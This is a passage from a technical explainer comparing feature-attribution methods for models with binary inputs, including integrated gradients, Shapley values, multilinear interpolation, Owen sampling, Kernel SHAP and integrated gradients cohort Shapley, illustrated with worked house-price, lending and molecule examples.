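Under casting, the slopes along the line are $6^t\ln 2$ for $x_1$ and $6^t\ln 3$ for $x_2$. The average of $6^t$ from 0 to 1 is $5/\ln 6 \approx 2.79$, so the attributions are about 1.93 for $x_1$ and 3.07 for $x_2$.

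For interpolation, we weight the four corner outputs:

$$g = (1-x_1)(1-x_2) + 2x_1(1-x_2) + 3(1-x_1)x_2 + 6x_1x_2 = (1+x_1)(1+2x_2).$$

Along the line, the slope in $x_1$ is $1+2t$, which averages 2, and the slope in $x_2$ is $2+2t$, which averages 3. These averages equal the Shapley values. If $x_1$ is switched first, it adds 1 and $x_2$ then adds 4. If $x_2$ is switched first, it adds 2 and $x_1$ then adds 3. Averaging over the two orders gives 2 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$.

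The casting answer divides the 5 in the ratio of $\ln 2$ to $\ln 3$, which makes sense if someone chose an exponential formula on purpose. For a trained network, only the four corner outputs are reliable, and the attributions of 2 and 3 depend only on those outputs.

### When continuous features change too

If some continuous features also change, the IG attributions for $g$ still depend only on valid inputs. For example, the slope of $g$ in floor area is a weighted average of the model's slopes in floor area for houses with and without a pool.

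The result is a hybrid, however, and need not equal the Shapley value. Suppose a pool adds value in proportion to the square of the floor area, so the price is $20 + 60a + 10a^2p$. This is already linear in $p$, so $g = f$. From the small house $(1,0)$ to the large one $(2,1)$, the price rises by 100. IG gives 76.7 to area and 23.3 to the pool, while the Shapley values are 75 and 25. The Shapley calculation changes the area in a single jump from 100 to 200 square metres, but IG follows the curve in between. For a continuous feature, that curve is real information about the model, so the hybrid seems reasonable.

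### Why the answer is unique for multilinear functions

Owen's theorem doesn't rule out a third method that does as well as IG and the Shapley value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) rules one out for functions that are the sum of a multilinear part, where no product contains the same feature twice, and an additive part, where each term depends on one feature.

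They were explaining changes in known formulas rather than in trained models. In one example, a firm's spending on a foreign good is the amount bought times the price times the exchange rate. The amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the slope at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5, but spending rose by only 86. Their method attributes about 8.6 of the rise to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86.

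Completeness is part of their definition of an attribution. They add five axioms, three of which (additivity, dummy and affine scale invariance) also appear in the theorems about IG. Anonymity requires that renaming the features doesn't change their attributions. Conditional nonnegativity requires that if a feature rises, and the output never falls as that feature rises between the two inputs, its attribution isn't negative.

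The additive part is easy to attribute because each term depends on only one feature. The dummy axiom assigns the other features zero attribution for that term, and completeness assigns the whole change in the term to the feature it depends on.

For the multilinear part, the outputs at the $2^k$ corners between the two inputs determine the function. Additivity and conditional nonnegativity make the attributions linear in those outputs, and dummy makes feature $i$'s attribution depend only on how the output changes when $i$ switches. Its attribution is therefore a weighted sum of those changes, with one weight for each setting of the other features. No weight can be negative, because we could then choose a multilinear function whose output changes with feature $i$ only at that setting, and increases there, yet feature $i$ would get a negative attribution.

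Completeness requires the output at every in-between corner to cancel from the total, so the total weight on switches into a corner must equal the total weight on switches out of it. Weights with this property describe a mixture of orders for switching features one at a time. Affine scale invariance makes the mixture the same for every pair of inputs, and anonymity gives every order equal weight. Only the Shapley value meets these conditions, and IG satisfies all the axioms, so IG must equal the Shapley value on these functions. Sun and Sundararajan found it somewhat surprising that every path method, however curved its path, reduces to a mixture of orders on these functions.

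Outside this class, the axioms no longer determine a unique method, because IG and the Shapley value both satisfy them but can differ. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two agree for all pairs of inputs only if the function is multilinear plus additive. For two features, the proof uses the straight line between the inputs to divide the rectangle between them into two triangles. The gap between IG and the Shapley value is half the difference between the integrals of $\partial^2 f/\partial x_1\partial x_2$, the strength of the interaction, over the two triangles. For the gap to vanish in every rectangle, the interaction must be constant, so the only joint term allowed is a multiple of $x_1x_2$. In $2^{x_1}\cdot 3^{x_2}$, the interaction is stronger on the side of the line where $x_2$ is larger, which is why casting gives $x_2$ an attribution of 3.07 instead of 3.

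The condition "for all pairs of inputs" is important. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023) show in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* that IG also matches the Shapley value between the all-zeros and all-ones corners for products such as $\cos(x_1)\cos(x_2)$, which apply the same function to every feature. They call these functions "quite special", since swapping the features never changes the product. A trained network is unlikely to have this symmetry.

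In their house-price paper, Hama and colleagues credit the agreement on multilinear plus additive functions to the 2017 paper that introduced IG, but Sun and Sundararajan proved it in 2011.

### The number of model calls

Hama and colleagues rejected interpolation largely for its cost, which by their count doubles with every binary input in the model.

IG only needs the interpolation at points on the straight line between the baseline and the target. If a feature has the same value in both, it keeps that value along the whole line, and every corner with the other value gets a weight of zero. Each point on the path therefore needs $2^k$ model calls, where $k$ is the number of features that differ. For two Bangalore houses that differ in 12 binary features, this is 4,096 calls per point, however many other binary features the model has.

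If only binary features change, we can reuse the same 4,096 outputs at every point on the line, because only their weights vary. We can also skip the numerical integration and use the Shapley weights directly. If floor area changes as well, each point needs its own 4,096 calls, so 500 steps take about 2 million calls, which is still manageable for a small network.

The growth is still exponential. Twenty differing features need about a million calls per point, and thirty need about a billion, so with thirty we would have to sample corners instead of using them all. Sun and Sundararajan give an exact algorithm whose running time grows with the number of products in the formula times the square of the number of features. It works well for a formula like amount times price times exchange rate. But a neural network isn't given as a short list of products, and its interpolation can take $2^k$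 products to write out.

### A cheaper interpolation that has no gradient where IG needs one

*Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* describes simplex interpolation (known in optimization as the Lovász extension), which fills in the cube using far fewer corners than multilinear interpolation. We sort the coordinates from largest to smallest, start at the all-zeros corner and switch features on in that order. This gives $k+1$ corners, whose weights are the gaps between successive values in the sorted list, with 1 added at the start and 0 at the end. At the point $(0.8, 0.2, 0.3)$, for example, multilinear interpolation would use all eight corners, but simplex interpolation uses only $(0,0,0)$, $(1,0,0)$, $(1,0,1)$ and $(1,1,1)$, with weights 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2.

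We now draw one random number between 0 and 1 for all the features and switch on those whose coordinates exceed it, whereas multilinear interpolation uses a separate draw for each feature.

In the look-up table paper, interpolating from fewer corners predicted about as accurately as multilinear interpolation and was much faster with eight or more features. With 12 features, it uses 13 corners instead of 4,096.

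The Lovász extension does not work for IG. It is linear on each of $k!$ pieces of the cube, one for each order of the coordinates. All the pieces meet along the line from all zeros to all ones, which is the line IG follows when the features switch together. In the example $2^{x_1}\cdot 3^{x_2}$, the extension's slopes in $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 4 where $x_1$ is larger, and 3 and 2 where $x_2$ is larger, so there is no single gradient on the line itself. The extension's value there is $1+5t$, a weighted average of the values at the two end corners, which contains no information about either feature separately.

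Software would still return attributions that pass the completeness check, as with tied features under casting. If its sorting routine puts the earlier column first, $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ gets 4.

Game theorists call the range of possible answers the Weber set. *On Decomposition of Solutions for Coalitional Games* (2019) defines it as all weighted averages of the attributions from the different switching orders. A result quoted in *The Intermediate Set and Limiting Superdifferential for Coalition Games* (2015) identifies this set with a generalized gradient of the Lovász extension at the all-zeros corner, where the pieces also meet. In the example, the set runs from $(1,4)$ to $(3,2)$. The Shapley value, $(2,3)$, is the midpoint, but we have to average over the orders ourselves to find it. Each order takes $k+1$ model calls, and there are $k!$ orders.

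### Impossible combinations

Multilinear interpolation avoids fractional inputs such as half a pool, but it relies on corners that mix baseline and target values, and some of these corners may be impossible. Suppose a lender's model has one feature for whether an applicant has ever had a loan and another for whether they have ever defaulted on one. The baseline applicant has never borrowed, and the target applicant has borrowed and defaulted. One of the two mixed corners is then an applicant who defaulted without ever having a loan.

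Let the model's approval probability be 0.5 for applicants who never borrowed, 0.7 for those who borrowed and repaid, and 0.1 for those who defaulted. Call its output for the impossible applicant $q$. The drop of 0.4 then divides into

$$\text{loan: } \frac{0.3 - q}{2}, \qquad \text{default: } \frac{q - 1.1}{2}.$$

If $q = 0.1$, the loan gets +0.1 and the default −0.5, which seems right. If $q = 0.9$, the loan gets −0.3 and the default −0.1, so most of the negative attribution goes to having borrowed. Data from real applicants can't determine which value of $q$ is correct. Casting has the same weakness at interior points. Here it arises because the coins are flipped independently even when the features depend on each other.

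Hama and colleagues (2023) argue that the model's output at an impossible input may be meaningless. Such inputs can also affect most of the calculation. Half of all orders of changing the features switch on the default before the loan, which creates an impossible input with a default but no loan. If five separate pairs of features are linked like this and all of them change, only 1 order in 32 avoids every impossible combination.

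Sundararajan and Najmi argue that IG has an advantage over the Shapley value because the Shapley value uses unrealistic inputs. For a picture with a black baseline, IG's path goes through dimmer versions of the picture, whereas the Shapley value mixes black pixels with real ones. This advantage doesn't apply to yes/no features. With casting, IG would evaluate the lender's model on applicants with half a loan and half a default, who are no more realistic than the applicant with a default and no loan.

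Choosing a baseline close to the target is a partial remedy, because fewer differences mean fewer mixed corners. Hama and colleagues picked each baseline house from the target's near neighbours partly for this reason. However, a single linked pair is enough to produce an invalid corner.

Cohort Shapley, which the 2023 paper describes, avoids impossible inputs by never running the model on a mixed input. For each group of features, it averages the predictions for the real records that match the target on those features, and it computes Shapley values from these averages. Suppose that, out of 100 applicants, 50 never borrowed, 40 borrowed and repaid, and 10 defaulted. The average approval probability is 0.54 for everyone, 0.58 for those who have borrowed and 0.1 for those who have defaulted. For an applicant who defaulted, the loan gets +0.02 and the default gets −0.46, regardless of the output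 $q$.

However, this method explains why the target differs from the average applicant rather than from a chosen baseline. It can also attribute some of the difference to a feature that the model ignores, if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. Sundararajan and Najmi computed Shapley values from averages over matching records for a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features. The other seven still got nonzero attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a defect, since an auditor might wrongly conclude that the model relies on a feature it ignores. Hama and colleagues see it as useful in fairness work, where a lender might discriminate through a substitute for a forbidden feature.

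Cohort Shapley also takes more computation than interpolation when few features differ from the baseline. Interpolation can skip the features that match the baseline, but cohort Shapley has no baseline, so it needs an average for every subset of all the features. The 2023 paper reduces the computation by running IG on a smoothed version of the averages, in which records that don't match the target lose weight gradually instead of dropping out. Each IG step then takes time proportional to the number of records times the number of features.

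## Cheaper ways to compute the interpolation

Applying IG to the interpolated model involves two averages. At each point on the line, the slope with respect to a feature is an average over corners, and the attribution is the average of those slopes along the line. Only the average over corners requires an exponential amount of computation.

### Integrating along the line

When only binary features change, the slope at $(t,\dots,t)$ is a sum of terms of the form $t^s(1-t)^{k-1-s}$, so it is a polynomial in $t$ of degree at most $k-1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature takes a weighted average of a function's values at $m$ specially chosen points, and gives the exact integral for any polynomial of degree up to $2m-1$. We therefore need only $k/2$ points, rounded up, to integrate the slope exactly. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) and *ShapleyOG* (2026) both use this rule for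 Shapley values.

For a product of three features that all switch on, each feature's slope is $t^2$ and its correct attribution is 1/3. The two-point rule averages the slopes at $t = 0.211$ and $t = 0.789$, which are 0.045 and 0.622, and gets 1/3. A sum over 100 equal steps gives 0.338.

For two houses that differ in 12 binary features, we need six points instead of the 500 steps. This saves little computation if we compute all 4,096 corner outputs anyway, since we can reuse them for every $t$. Using fewer points helps more when we have to estimate the corner average separately at each point. If floor area changes too, the slope is usually no longer a polynomial, and the rule is only approximate.

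Computing the integral exactly doesn't make casting more faithful. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) builds a graph neural network whose output is a polynomial. If the network has $L$ layers, $2^{L-1}$ points are enough to integrate its gradients exactly. But the method uses gradients of the network itself rather than of an interpolation. The lender's formulas $u_c$ are also polynomials. Two points integrate their gradients exactly, but the job's attribution, $\tfrac12 - \tfrac c6$, still depends on the arbitrary number $c$.

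### Owen sampling

Okhrati and Lipani (2020), in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, replaced the average over all corners with a few random ones. Their method, Owen sampling, estimates the attribution of feature $i$ as follows:

1. Take a value of $t$ from an evenly spaced grid between 0 and 1.
2. Give every other feature its target value with probability $t$ and its baseline value otherwise.
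3. Run the model with feature $i$ at its baseline value and again at its target value, and record the difference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 (Okhrati and Lipani used two draws per value of $t$), do the same for the rest of the grid, and average all the differences.

We can use the same draw for every feature. We run the model on the drawn input, then switch each feature in turn and run it again. For $k$ features, this takes $k+1$ model calls per draw instead of $2k$, as Pollmann and Staudacher (2026) point out in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*.

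They also prove the method is biased, meaning its estimates are wrong on average. Their example amounts to a lender who approves anyone with at least two of three things: a job, a guarantor and savings. The job changes the decision only if the applicant has exactly one of the other two, which happens with probability $2t(1-t)$. The integral of this probability is 1/3, the correct share. But on the grid $0, \tfrac12, 1$, its values are $0, \tfrac12, 0$, which average 1/6. The three attributions then add up to 1/2 on average, although the output changes by 1.

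More draws at the same values of $t$ can't correct this, but a finer grid gradually can. With $Q$ grid points, the expected answer is $(Q-2)/(3(Q-1))$, which is 0.3 for 11 points and 0.33 for 101. The grid gives its two endpoints the same weight as the points between them, so the draws include too many groups with none or all of the other features switched on. The trapezoid rule halves the weight of the endpoints but still gives only 1/4 on the three-point grid.

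Gauss–Legendre points remove the bias, because the draws give an unbiased estimate of the slope at each point and the rule combines the slopes exactly. Two points are enough for this lender.

Another solution is to draw $t$ at random between 0 and 1. The number of other features that are on is then equally likely to be any number from 0 to $k-1$. We get the same distribution by first drawing how many of them are on and then drawing a random group of that size. Pollmann and Staudacher analyse both versions and improve on them with stratified sampling, which fixes in advance how many draws come from each part of the range. This removes the error caused by drawing some sizes too often by chance. In the lender example, it removes all the error, because the job's effect depends only on how many of the other two features are on. Their stratified estimator also outperformed the original method in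 tests on cooperative games and machine-learning models.

With independent random draws, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of draws, so we need four times as many to halve the typical error. For the job's share of 1/3, the standard error is 0.047 with 100 draws and 0.0047 with 10,000. If the model's output lies between 0 and 1, the standard error after $N$ draws is at most $1/\sqrt N$, no matter how many features change, so sampling avoids the exponential computation. But if a difference of 1 is split among 1,000 features, the average attribution is 0.001, and even a small error can put them in the wrong order.

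### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values by regression. It looks for attributions $\phi_i$ such that the output for each group $S$ of switched features is close to the baseline output plus the sum of the group's attributions. Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, give the weight of each group in the fit:

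$$w_S = \frac{k-1}{\binom{k}{|S|}\,|S|\,(k-|S|)}.$$

The fit must also satisfy completeness exactly. With 12 features, a group of one has weight 1/12 and a group of six has weight 1/3024, so the smallest and largest groups matter most.

If we include every group, the weighted least-squares solution is the Shapley value. For $2^{x_1}\cdot 3^{x_2}$, switching on $x_1$ alone adds 1 and switching on $x_2$ alone adds 2, but switching on both adds 5, which is 2 more than their sum. The two single-feature groups have equal weights, so the regression divides the extra 2 equally and gives 2 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, the same answer as before.

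In practice, Kernel SHAP samples the groups. Rozemberczki and colleagues report that its estimates converge to the Shapley value but have a small bias. An unbiased version has much larger variance. Sampling each group together with its complement (all the other features) makes the estimates converge about ten times faster. *PolySHAP* (2026) fits a polynomial with interaction terms instead of a sum of single-feature effects, and obtains more accurate estimates on several benchmark data sets.

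### An estimator with different weights

Liu and colleagues propose a version of Owen sampling that concentrates on very small and very large groups. With 15 features and $t = \tfrac12$, about 94% of ordinary draws switch on between 4 and 10 of the other 14 features. Liu and colleagues instead sort the groups into strata by size and give every size the same chance at $t = \tfrac12$. They favour small groups when $t$ is below one half and large groups when it is above. When a selected size has at most 100 groups, they use every group of that size. They then reweight the results and combine them across values of $t$ with Simpson's rule, using 11 grid points for fewer than 20 features and 21 otherwise.

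The reweighting does not restore the Shapley weights. With 15 features, the method allots only 75 draws across nine values of $t$, so some group sizes get no draws at a given $t$ and their weight goes to the other sizes. Sizes whose groups are all included also get extra weight. Liu and colleagues prove that the result is an unbiased estimate of a semivalue, a weighted average of a feature's effects in which the weights depend only on group size. This semivalue gives most of its weight to the smallest and largest sizes, whereas the Shapley value gives every size the same total weight. The two agree when features don't interact, but otherwise the estimates needn't add up to the total change.

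Their experiments measure global importance rather than explain single predictions. The value of a group of features is the accuracy of a model retrained on those features alone, so there is no target or baseline input. To score a ranking, they remove the top features one at a time, retrain after each removal and add up the losses in performance, with less weight on later removals. A higher score means a better ranking. LightGBM is a model built from decision trees, and TabM is a neural network.

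| Data | Model | Score, sampled | Score, exact Shapley | Time, sampled | Time, exact Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material strength, 15 features | LightGBM | 0.5319 | 0.5320 | 15 s | 12 min |
| | TabM | 0.4925 | 0.4912 | 4.3 min | 197 min |
| Income, 11 features | LightGBM | 0.0732 | 0.0700 | 58 s | 2.9 min |
| | TabM | 0.0543 | 0.0543 | 4.8 min | 19 min |
| Crime rates, 121 features | LightGBM | 0.2014 | not feasible | 5.1 min | not feasible |
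| | TabM | 0.2409 | not feasible | 28 min | not feasible |

These scores don't measure how close the estimates are to Shapley values. Of the methods Liu and colleagues tested, the exact Shapley ranking scored highest in only one of the four settings where they could compute it. The method looks useful for choosing features when every group requires a new training run. An unbiased version of Owen sampling is safer for dividing the difference between two predictions.

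### Models whose structure removes the exponential cost

For some models, we can calculate the average over corners directly. The simplest case is a product with one factor per feature. Suppose that switching feature $j$ multiplies the output by $u_j$, whatever the other features are. The draws for different features are independent, so the expected product is the product of the expected factors, and the slope in feature $i$ is

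$$v(\emptyset)\,(u_i - 1)\prod_{j\neq i}(1 - t + t\,u_j),$$

where $v(\emptyset)$ is the output at the baseline. In place of $2^{k-1}$ corners there are $k-1$ factors. For $2^{x_1}\cdot 3^{x_2}$, the slope in $x_1$ is $1+2t$, as before.

Mohammadi and colleagues combine this formula with Gauss–Legendre quadrature. They compute the full product once at each point and divide out one factor for each feature, so the work grows with $k$ times the number of points. For a survival model with 396,065 features, the exact calculation took about five minutes on a graphics processor. They can calculate in advance how many points a given accuracy requires, so allowing an error of one millionth reduced the time to 0.36 seconds.

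Logistic regression also fits this form, but only if we explain the odds instead of the probability. In the lender's logistic model, the job's Shapley value was 80% of the rise in probability, but it is only 66% of the rise in odds. We therefore gain speed by answering a different question, which isn't always the one an applicant would ask.

The algorithm by Sun and Sundararajan covers sums of products. It relies on additivity, which lets us attribute each product separately and add up the results. If three features go from $r_1,r_2,r_3$ to $s_1,s_2,s_3$, the attribution of the first for the product of all three is

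$$(s_1-r_1)\left(\frac{s_2s_3+r_2r_3}{3}+\frac{s_2r_3+r_2s_3}{6}\right).$$

For the firm buying a foreign good, the amount's share of 8.6 comes from this formula, as $(18+1)/3 + (12+1.5)/6$.

Decision trees are sums of products too, with one product for each leaf. An input reaches a leaf if it passes every test on the way there. Suppose a leaf with value $c$ requires $a$ of the features to have their target values and $b$ others to have their baseline values. Each leaf that mixed inputs can reach has such a pair of numbers, and any remaining features don't matter. At the point $t$, an input reaches the leaf with probability $t^a(1-t)^b$. Integrating the slopes shows that the leaf adds

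$$c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}$$

to the attribution of each of the $a$ features, and subtracts $c\,a!\,(b-1)!/(a+b)!$ from that of each of the $b$ features. We add this up over all the leaves, and over all the trees if there are several. The cost depends on the number and depth of the leaves, not on $2^k$. If a tree approves only applicants with both a job and a guarantor, one leaf has $c=1$, $a=2$ and $b=0$, and each feature gets 1/2.

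Models with few interactions also need little computation. If a model is a sum of parts that each use at most $q$ features, we can calculate each part's Shapley values from at most $2^q$ corners. With 36 features that interact only in pairs, there are 630 pairs with four corners each, compared with 69 billion corners for the whole model.

For pairwise interactions, we don't even need to know the parts. The effect of switching on feature $i$ is then a constant $c_i$ plus a term $c_{ij}$ for every other feature $j$ that is already on. Take any group of the other features and its complement. Each $j$ is in exactly one of the two, so the average of the two effects is

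$$c_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i} c_{ij},$$

which is exactly the Shapley value. One draw and its opposite therefore give exact attributions for all 36 features in 74 model calls. This helps to explain why sampling complementary groups works so well in Kernel SHAP. Okhrati and Lipani use the same idea in a second algorithm, halved Owen sampling, which reuses every draw with the on and off features swapped.

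A neural network usually provides no guarantee of this kind, and if three or more features interact, the shortcut gives only an approximation.

### Integrated gradients cohort Shapley

Cohort Shapley, which averages the predictions for real records that match the target, also takes exponential time to compute. Hama and colleagues avoid this with a smoothed version, integrated gradients cohort Shapley (IGCS), in which records can partly match the target.

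Give each feature $j$ a number $z_j$ between 0 and 1, and let $J_i$ be the set of features on which record $i$ doesn't match the target. The record's weight, and the weighted average of the predictions $f_i$, are

$$s_i(z)=\prod_{j\in J_i}(1-z_j), \qquad \nu(z)=\frac{\sum_i f_i\,s_i(z)}{\sum_i s_i(z)}.$$

When every $z_j$ is 0, all records count equally and $\nu$ is the overall average. When every $z_j$ is 1, $\nu$ averages only the records that match the target on every feature. IGCS applies IG to $\nu$ along the straight line between these two points. Points along the line represent degrees of matching, so the method works whether or not the features are binary, and the model never has to run on an impossible input such as half a pool.

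Of the 100 loan applicants in the earlier example, 50 never borrowed, 40 borrowed and repaid, and 10 defaulted. Their approval probabilities are 0.5, 0.7 and 0.1 respectively. The target defaulted. Halfway along the line, each person who never borrowed differs from the target on both features and has a weight of 1/4. Each person who repaid differs on one feature and has a weight of 1/2, and each person who defaulted has a weight of 1. The weighted average approval probability is 0.5. Over the whole line, IGCS attributes −0.013 to the loan and −0.427 to the default, while Cohort Shapley attributes +0.02 and −0.46. Both pairs add up to −0.44, but the two methods give the loan's small attribution opposite signs.

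With $n$ records, $d$ features and $R$ points on the path, the whole calculation takes time proportional to $nRd$. The method needs only a list of records and predictions, so an auditor can use it on a proprietary model. It also works on observed outcomes or a model's errors.

### Is the weighted average nearly multilinear?

IGCS would equal cohort Shapley if $\nu$ were multilinear, but $\nu$ is a ratio of two multilinear functions, which generally isn't multilinear. Hama and colleagues argue that it is close to multilinear when there are many features. The target always has a weight of 1. The weight of any other record is a product of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each feature on which it differs from the target, and a product of many such numbers is usually tiny. The denominator is then close to 1, so $\nu$ is close to its numerator.

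They make this precise for the case where every other record differs from the target on at least a fraction $a$ of the features. If we pick a point $z$ uniformly at random, the other records' total weight is at least $\varepsilon$ with probability no greater than

$$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\lfloor ad\rfloor/4}.$$

With 2,000 records, 1,024 features, $a=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is about 0.3%. With 16 features, it is greater than 1, so it is uninformative.

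Even with many features, the argument has a gap, because IG follows a path rather than using random points. The path starts where every record has a weight of 1 and the denominator is $n$. Suppose that 2,000 records each differ from the target on 100 features. After 12% of the path, their total weight has fallen below 0.01, and $\nu$ has almost reached the target's own prediction. Nearly all the change that IGCS divides among the features therefore occurs in the small region where the approximation fails. The theorem doesn't limit the difference between IGCS and cohort Shapley, so we have to rely on experiments.

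### Experiments with 16 and 1,024 features

The 16-feature data describe electron collisions at CERN. A neural network predicts a collision's invariant mass from the particles' momenta, energies and charges. Hama and colleagues explained 2,000 held-out predictions, counting two values as similar if they differed by no more than 10% of the feature's range. To score each ranking, they added or removed the matching conditions in order of importance and measured how quickly the average prediction changed. IGCS scored 9.73 for adding conditions and 8.84 for removing them, compared with 10.21 and 9.18 for exact cohort Shapley. On the network's errors, IGCS scored 1.16 and 0.99, compared with 1.24 and 1.03 for exact cohort Shapley.

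So IGCS kept about 93% to 96% of cohort Shapley's score, although the theorem gives no guarantee in this case. Ordinary IG scored only 2.26 and 2.19 on the predictions, but this test measures changes in the averages that cohort Shapley uses. When Hama and colleagues instead changed the model's inputs from a baseline to a target, IG scored 18.3 and 16.3, while IGCS scored about 6 on both tests. IGCS takes less computation than IG on the interpolated model, but it is not a good substitute for measuring how the model reacts to a changed input.

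The second data set describes molecules by 1,024 yes/no features, each recording whether certain chemical fragments are present. The outcome is logP, a measure of whether a molecule dissolves more readily in fat or in water. Cohort Shapley values can't be computed exactly here, so Hama and colleagues compared IGCS with estimates of them from random sampling. They left out ordinary IG because all the features are binary, although they had used casting for the Bangalore houses.

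| Method | Score, adding | Score, removing | Seconds per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 2,049 samples | 0.052 | 0.063 | 0.52 |
| Sampling, 100,000 samples | 0.071 | 0.060 | 14.8 |
| Sampling, 500,000 samples | 0.149 | 0.179 | 74.5 |
| IGCS, 50 steps | 0.318 | 0.637 | 0.52 |
| IGCS, 200 steps | 0.330 | 0.664 | 0.66 |

IGCS ranked the features far better in half a second than sampling did in more than a minute. Sampling struggled because the attributions were so small that modest noise was enough to change their order. For one randomly chosen molecule, they split a difference of 1.66 in logP among 1,024 features, and the largest was about 0.03. However, the comparison used plain sampling, without stratification or complementary groups. It also can't show how close IGCS came to the exact cohort Shapley values.

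The individual attributions made chemical sense. A feature that indicates nitrogen, which makes molecules more soluble in water, had a negative attribution. Another feature usually indicates a chain of three carbon atoms. Across all 2,000 molecules, its attribution was positive whenever the feature was present and negative whenever it was absent.

Hama and colleagues also applied IGCS to the recorded and predicted logP of the molecule with the largest error. One fragment received an attribution of 0.032 for the recorded value but 0.009 for the prediction. Only 26 of the 2,000 molecules contained this fragment, which suggests that the network had too few examples to learn its effect.

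## Paths that jump from 0 to 1

Multilinear interpolation avoids evaluating the model on a house with half a pool, but each point on the line requires an average over houses with and without one. A jump path avoids half pools without this averaging, because the house has no pool until a certain point on the path and has one from then on, while its floor area grows steadily from the baseline's to the target's.

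### The construction

As $t$ runs from 0 to 1, the continuous features move in a straight line from baseline to target, as in ordinary IG. Each binary feature $j$ that differs switches at a single time $\tau_j$. Write $x_C(t)$ for the continuous features at time $t$ and $z(t)$ for the binary ones, which are always 0 or 1. A continuous feature $i$ gets

$$A_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(z(t),x_C(t)\bigr)\,dt,$$

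and a binary feature $j$ gets the change in output when it switches,

$$A_j = f\bigl(z^+,x_C(\tau_j)\bigr) - f\bigl(z^-,x_C(\tau_j)\bigr),$$

where $z^-$ and $z^+$ are the binary features just before and just after the switch. Both terms are predictions for inputs whose binary features are 0 or 1.

Hama and colleagues justify this credit with the fundamental theorem of calculus. If only one feature changes along a stretch of the path, the integral of the output's slope with respect to that feature is the difference between the outputs at the two ends, whatever the model does in between. We can therefore compute the difference directly, even if the model can't take 0.5 as an input.

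In the first house-price model, $20+60a+10ap$, suppose $p$ jumps from 0 to 1 halfway between the small house and the large one. The area is then 150 square metres, so the pool adds 15. Area adds 30 before the jump, when the slope in $a$ is 60, and 35 after it, when the slope is 70. The attributions are therefore 65 for area and 15 for the pool, which add up to 80. The model with the hidden bulge gives the same attributions, because its extra term is zero whenever $p$ is 0 or 1.

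Completeness holds for any choice of jump times. We attribute the change in output during each smooth stretch to the continuous features, and the change at each jump to the binary feature that jumps. These changes sum to $f(x)-f(x')$ because each starts at the output value where the previous one ended. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019), which extends IG to models whose output can change abruptly, uses the same division into smooth stretches and isolated jumps.

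### When to jump

If the pool jumps at time $\tau$, its attribution is $10+10\tau$ and area's is $70-10\tau$. The pool's attribution therefore ranges from 10 to 20, depending only on when it jumps. Hama and colleagues consider the midpoint natural when there is only one binary feature, but add that no axiom supports it.

One argument for jumping at the midpoint is that explaining the small house against the large one should give the same attributions as the reverse comparison, with the signs flipped. IG and the Shapley value both do this. A pool that jumps a quarter of the way along gets 12.5 on the way up and −17.5 on the way back, because the two jumps happen at different floor areas. The midpoint is the only fixed time that avoids this problem. Random jump times also avoid it on average if their distribution is symmetric around the midpoint.

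Jumping at the midpoint approximates the average over all jump times. Let $D(t)$ be the effect of switching on the pool at time $t$. The pool's attribution is $D(\tfrac12)$ for a midpoint jump and $\int_0^1 D(t)\,dt$ for the average. These are equal if $D$ is a straight line, as in the house example. Otherwise, they differ by at most $M/24$, where $M$ is the largest absolute value of $D$'s second derivative. When the price is $20p+60a+10a^2p$, the pool's attribution is 22.5 with the midpoint jump and 23.3 with the average.

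### One function with four treatments

The choice makes a larger difference for $f(x,b)=x^2b^2$, where $x$ is continuous and $b$ is binary. The baseline is $(0,0)$ and the target is $(1,1)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1.

With casting, both features equal $t$ along the line. The slopes $2xb^2$ and $2x^2b$ are then both $2t^3$, which averages 1/2.

With a midpoint jump, $b$ is 0 for the first half of the path, so the output stays at 0 and $x$ gets no attribution. At the jump, $x=\tfrac12$, so the output rises to 1/4 and $b$ gets 1/4. After the jump, the function is $x^2$, which rises from 1/4 to 1, so $x$ gets 3/4.

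For interpolation, the output is 0 at $b=0$ and $x^2$ at $b=1$, so $g=x^2b$. Its slope in $x$ is $2t^2$, which averages 2/3, and its slope in $b$ is $t^2$, which averages 1/3.

For the Shapley value, whichever feature switches first changes nothing and the other adds 1, so each averages 1/2.

| Method | $x$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Casting | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Jump at the midpoint | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Multilinear interpolation | 2/3 | 1/3 |
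| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Casting matches the Shapley value here by coincidence. It divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, so for $x^2b^c$ it gives $b$ a share of $c/(2+c)$, which can take any value between 0 and 1 depending on $c$. Under each of the other three methods, the attributions are the same for every positive $c$.

A jump at time $\tau$ gives $b$ an attribution of $\tau^2$. If we draw $\tau$ at random so that $b$ has jumped by time $t$ with probability $t^c$, $b$'s average attribution is $c/(2+c)$, the same as from casting. Casting therefore implicitly sets the jump time through the exponent $c$, which depends on the shape the model happens to have between 0 and 1.

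The coding of the continuous feature also affects the results. Suppose the data record $s=x^2$ instead of $x$, such as a square plot's area instead of its side length. Casting now gives 1/3 to $s$ and 2/3 to $b$, while the midpoint jump and interpolation both give 1/2 to each. The Shapley value is still 1/2 for each. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) points out that no nonlinear transformation of a single feature changes Shapley values, because they depend only on the feature's starting and ending values.

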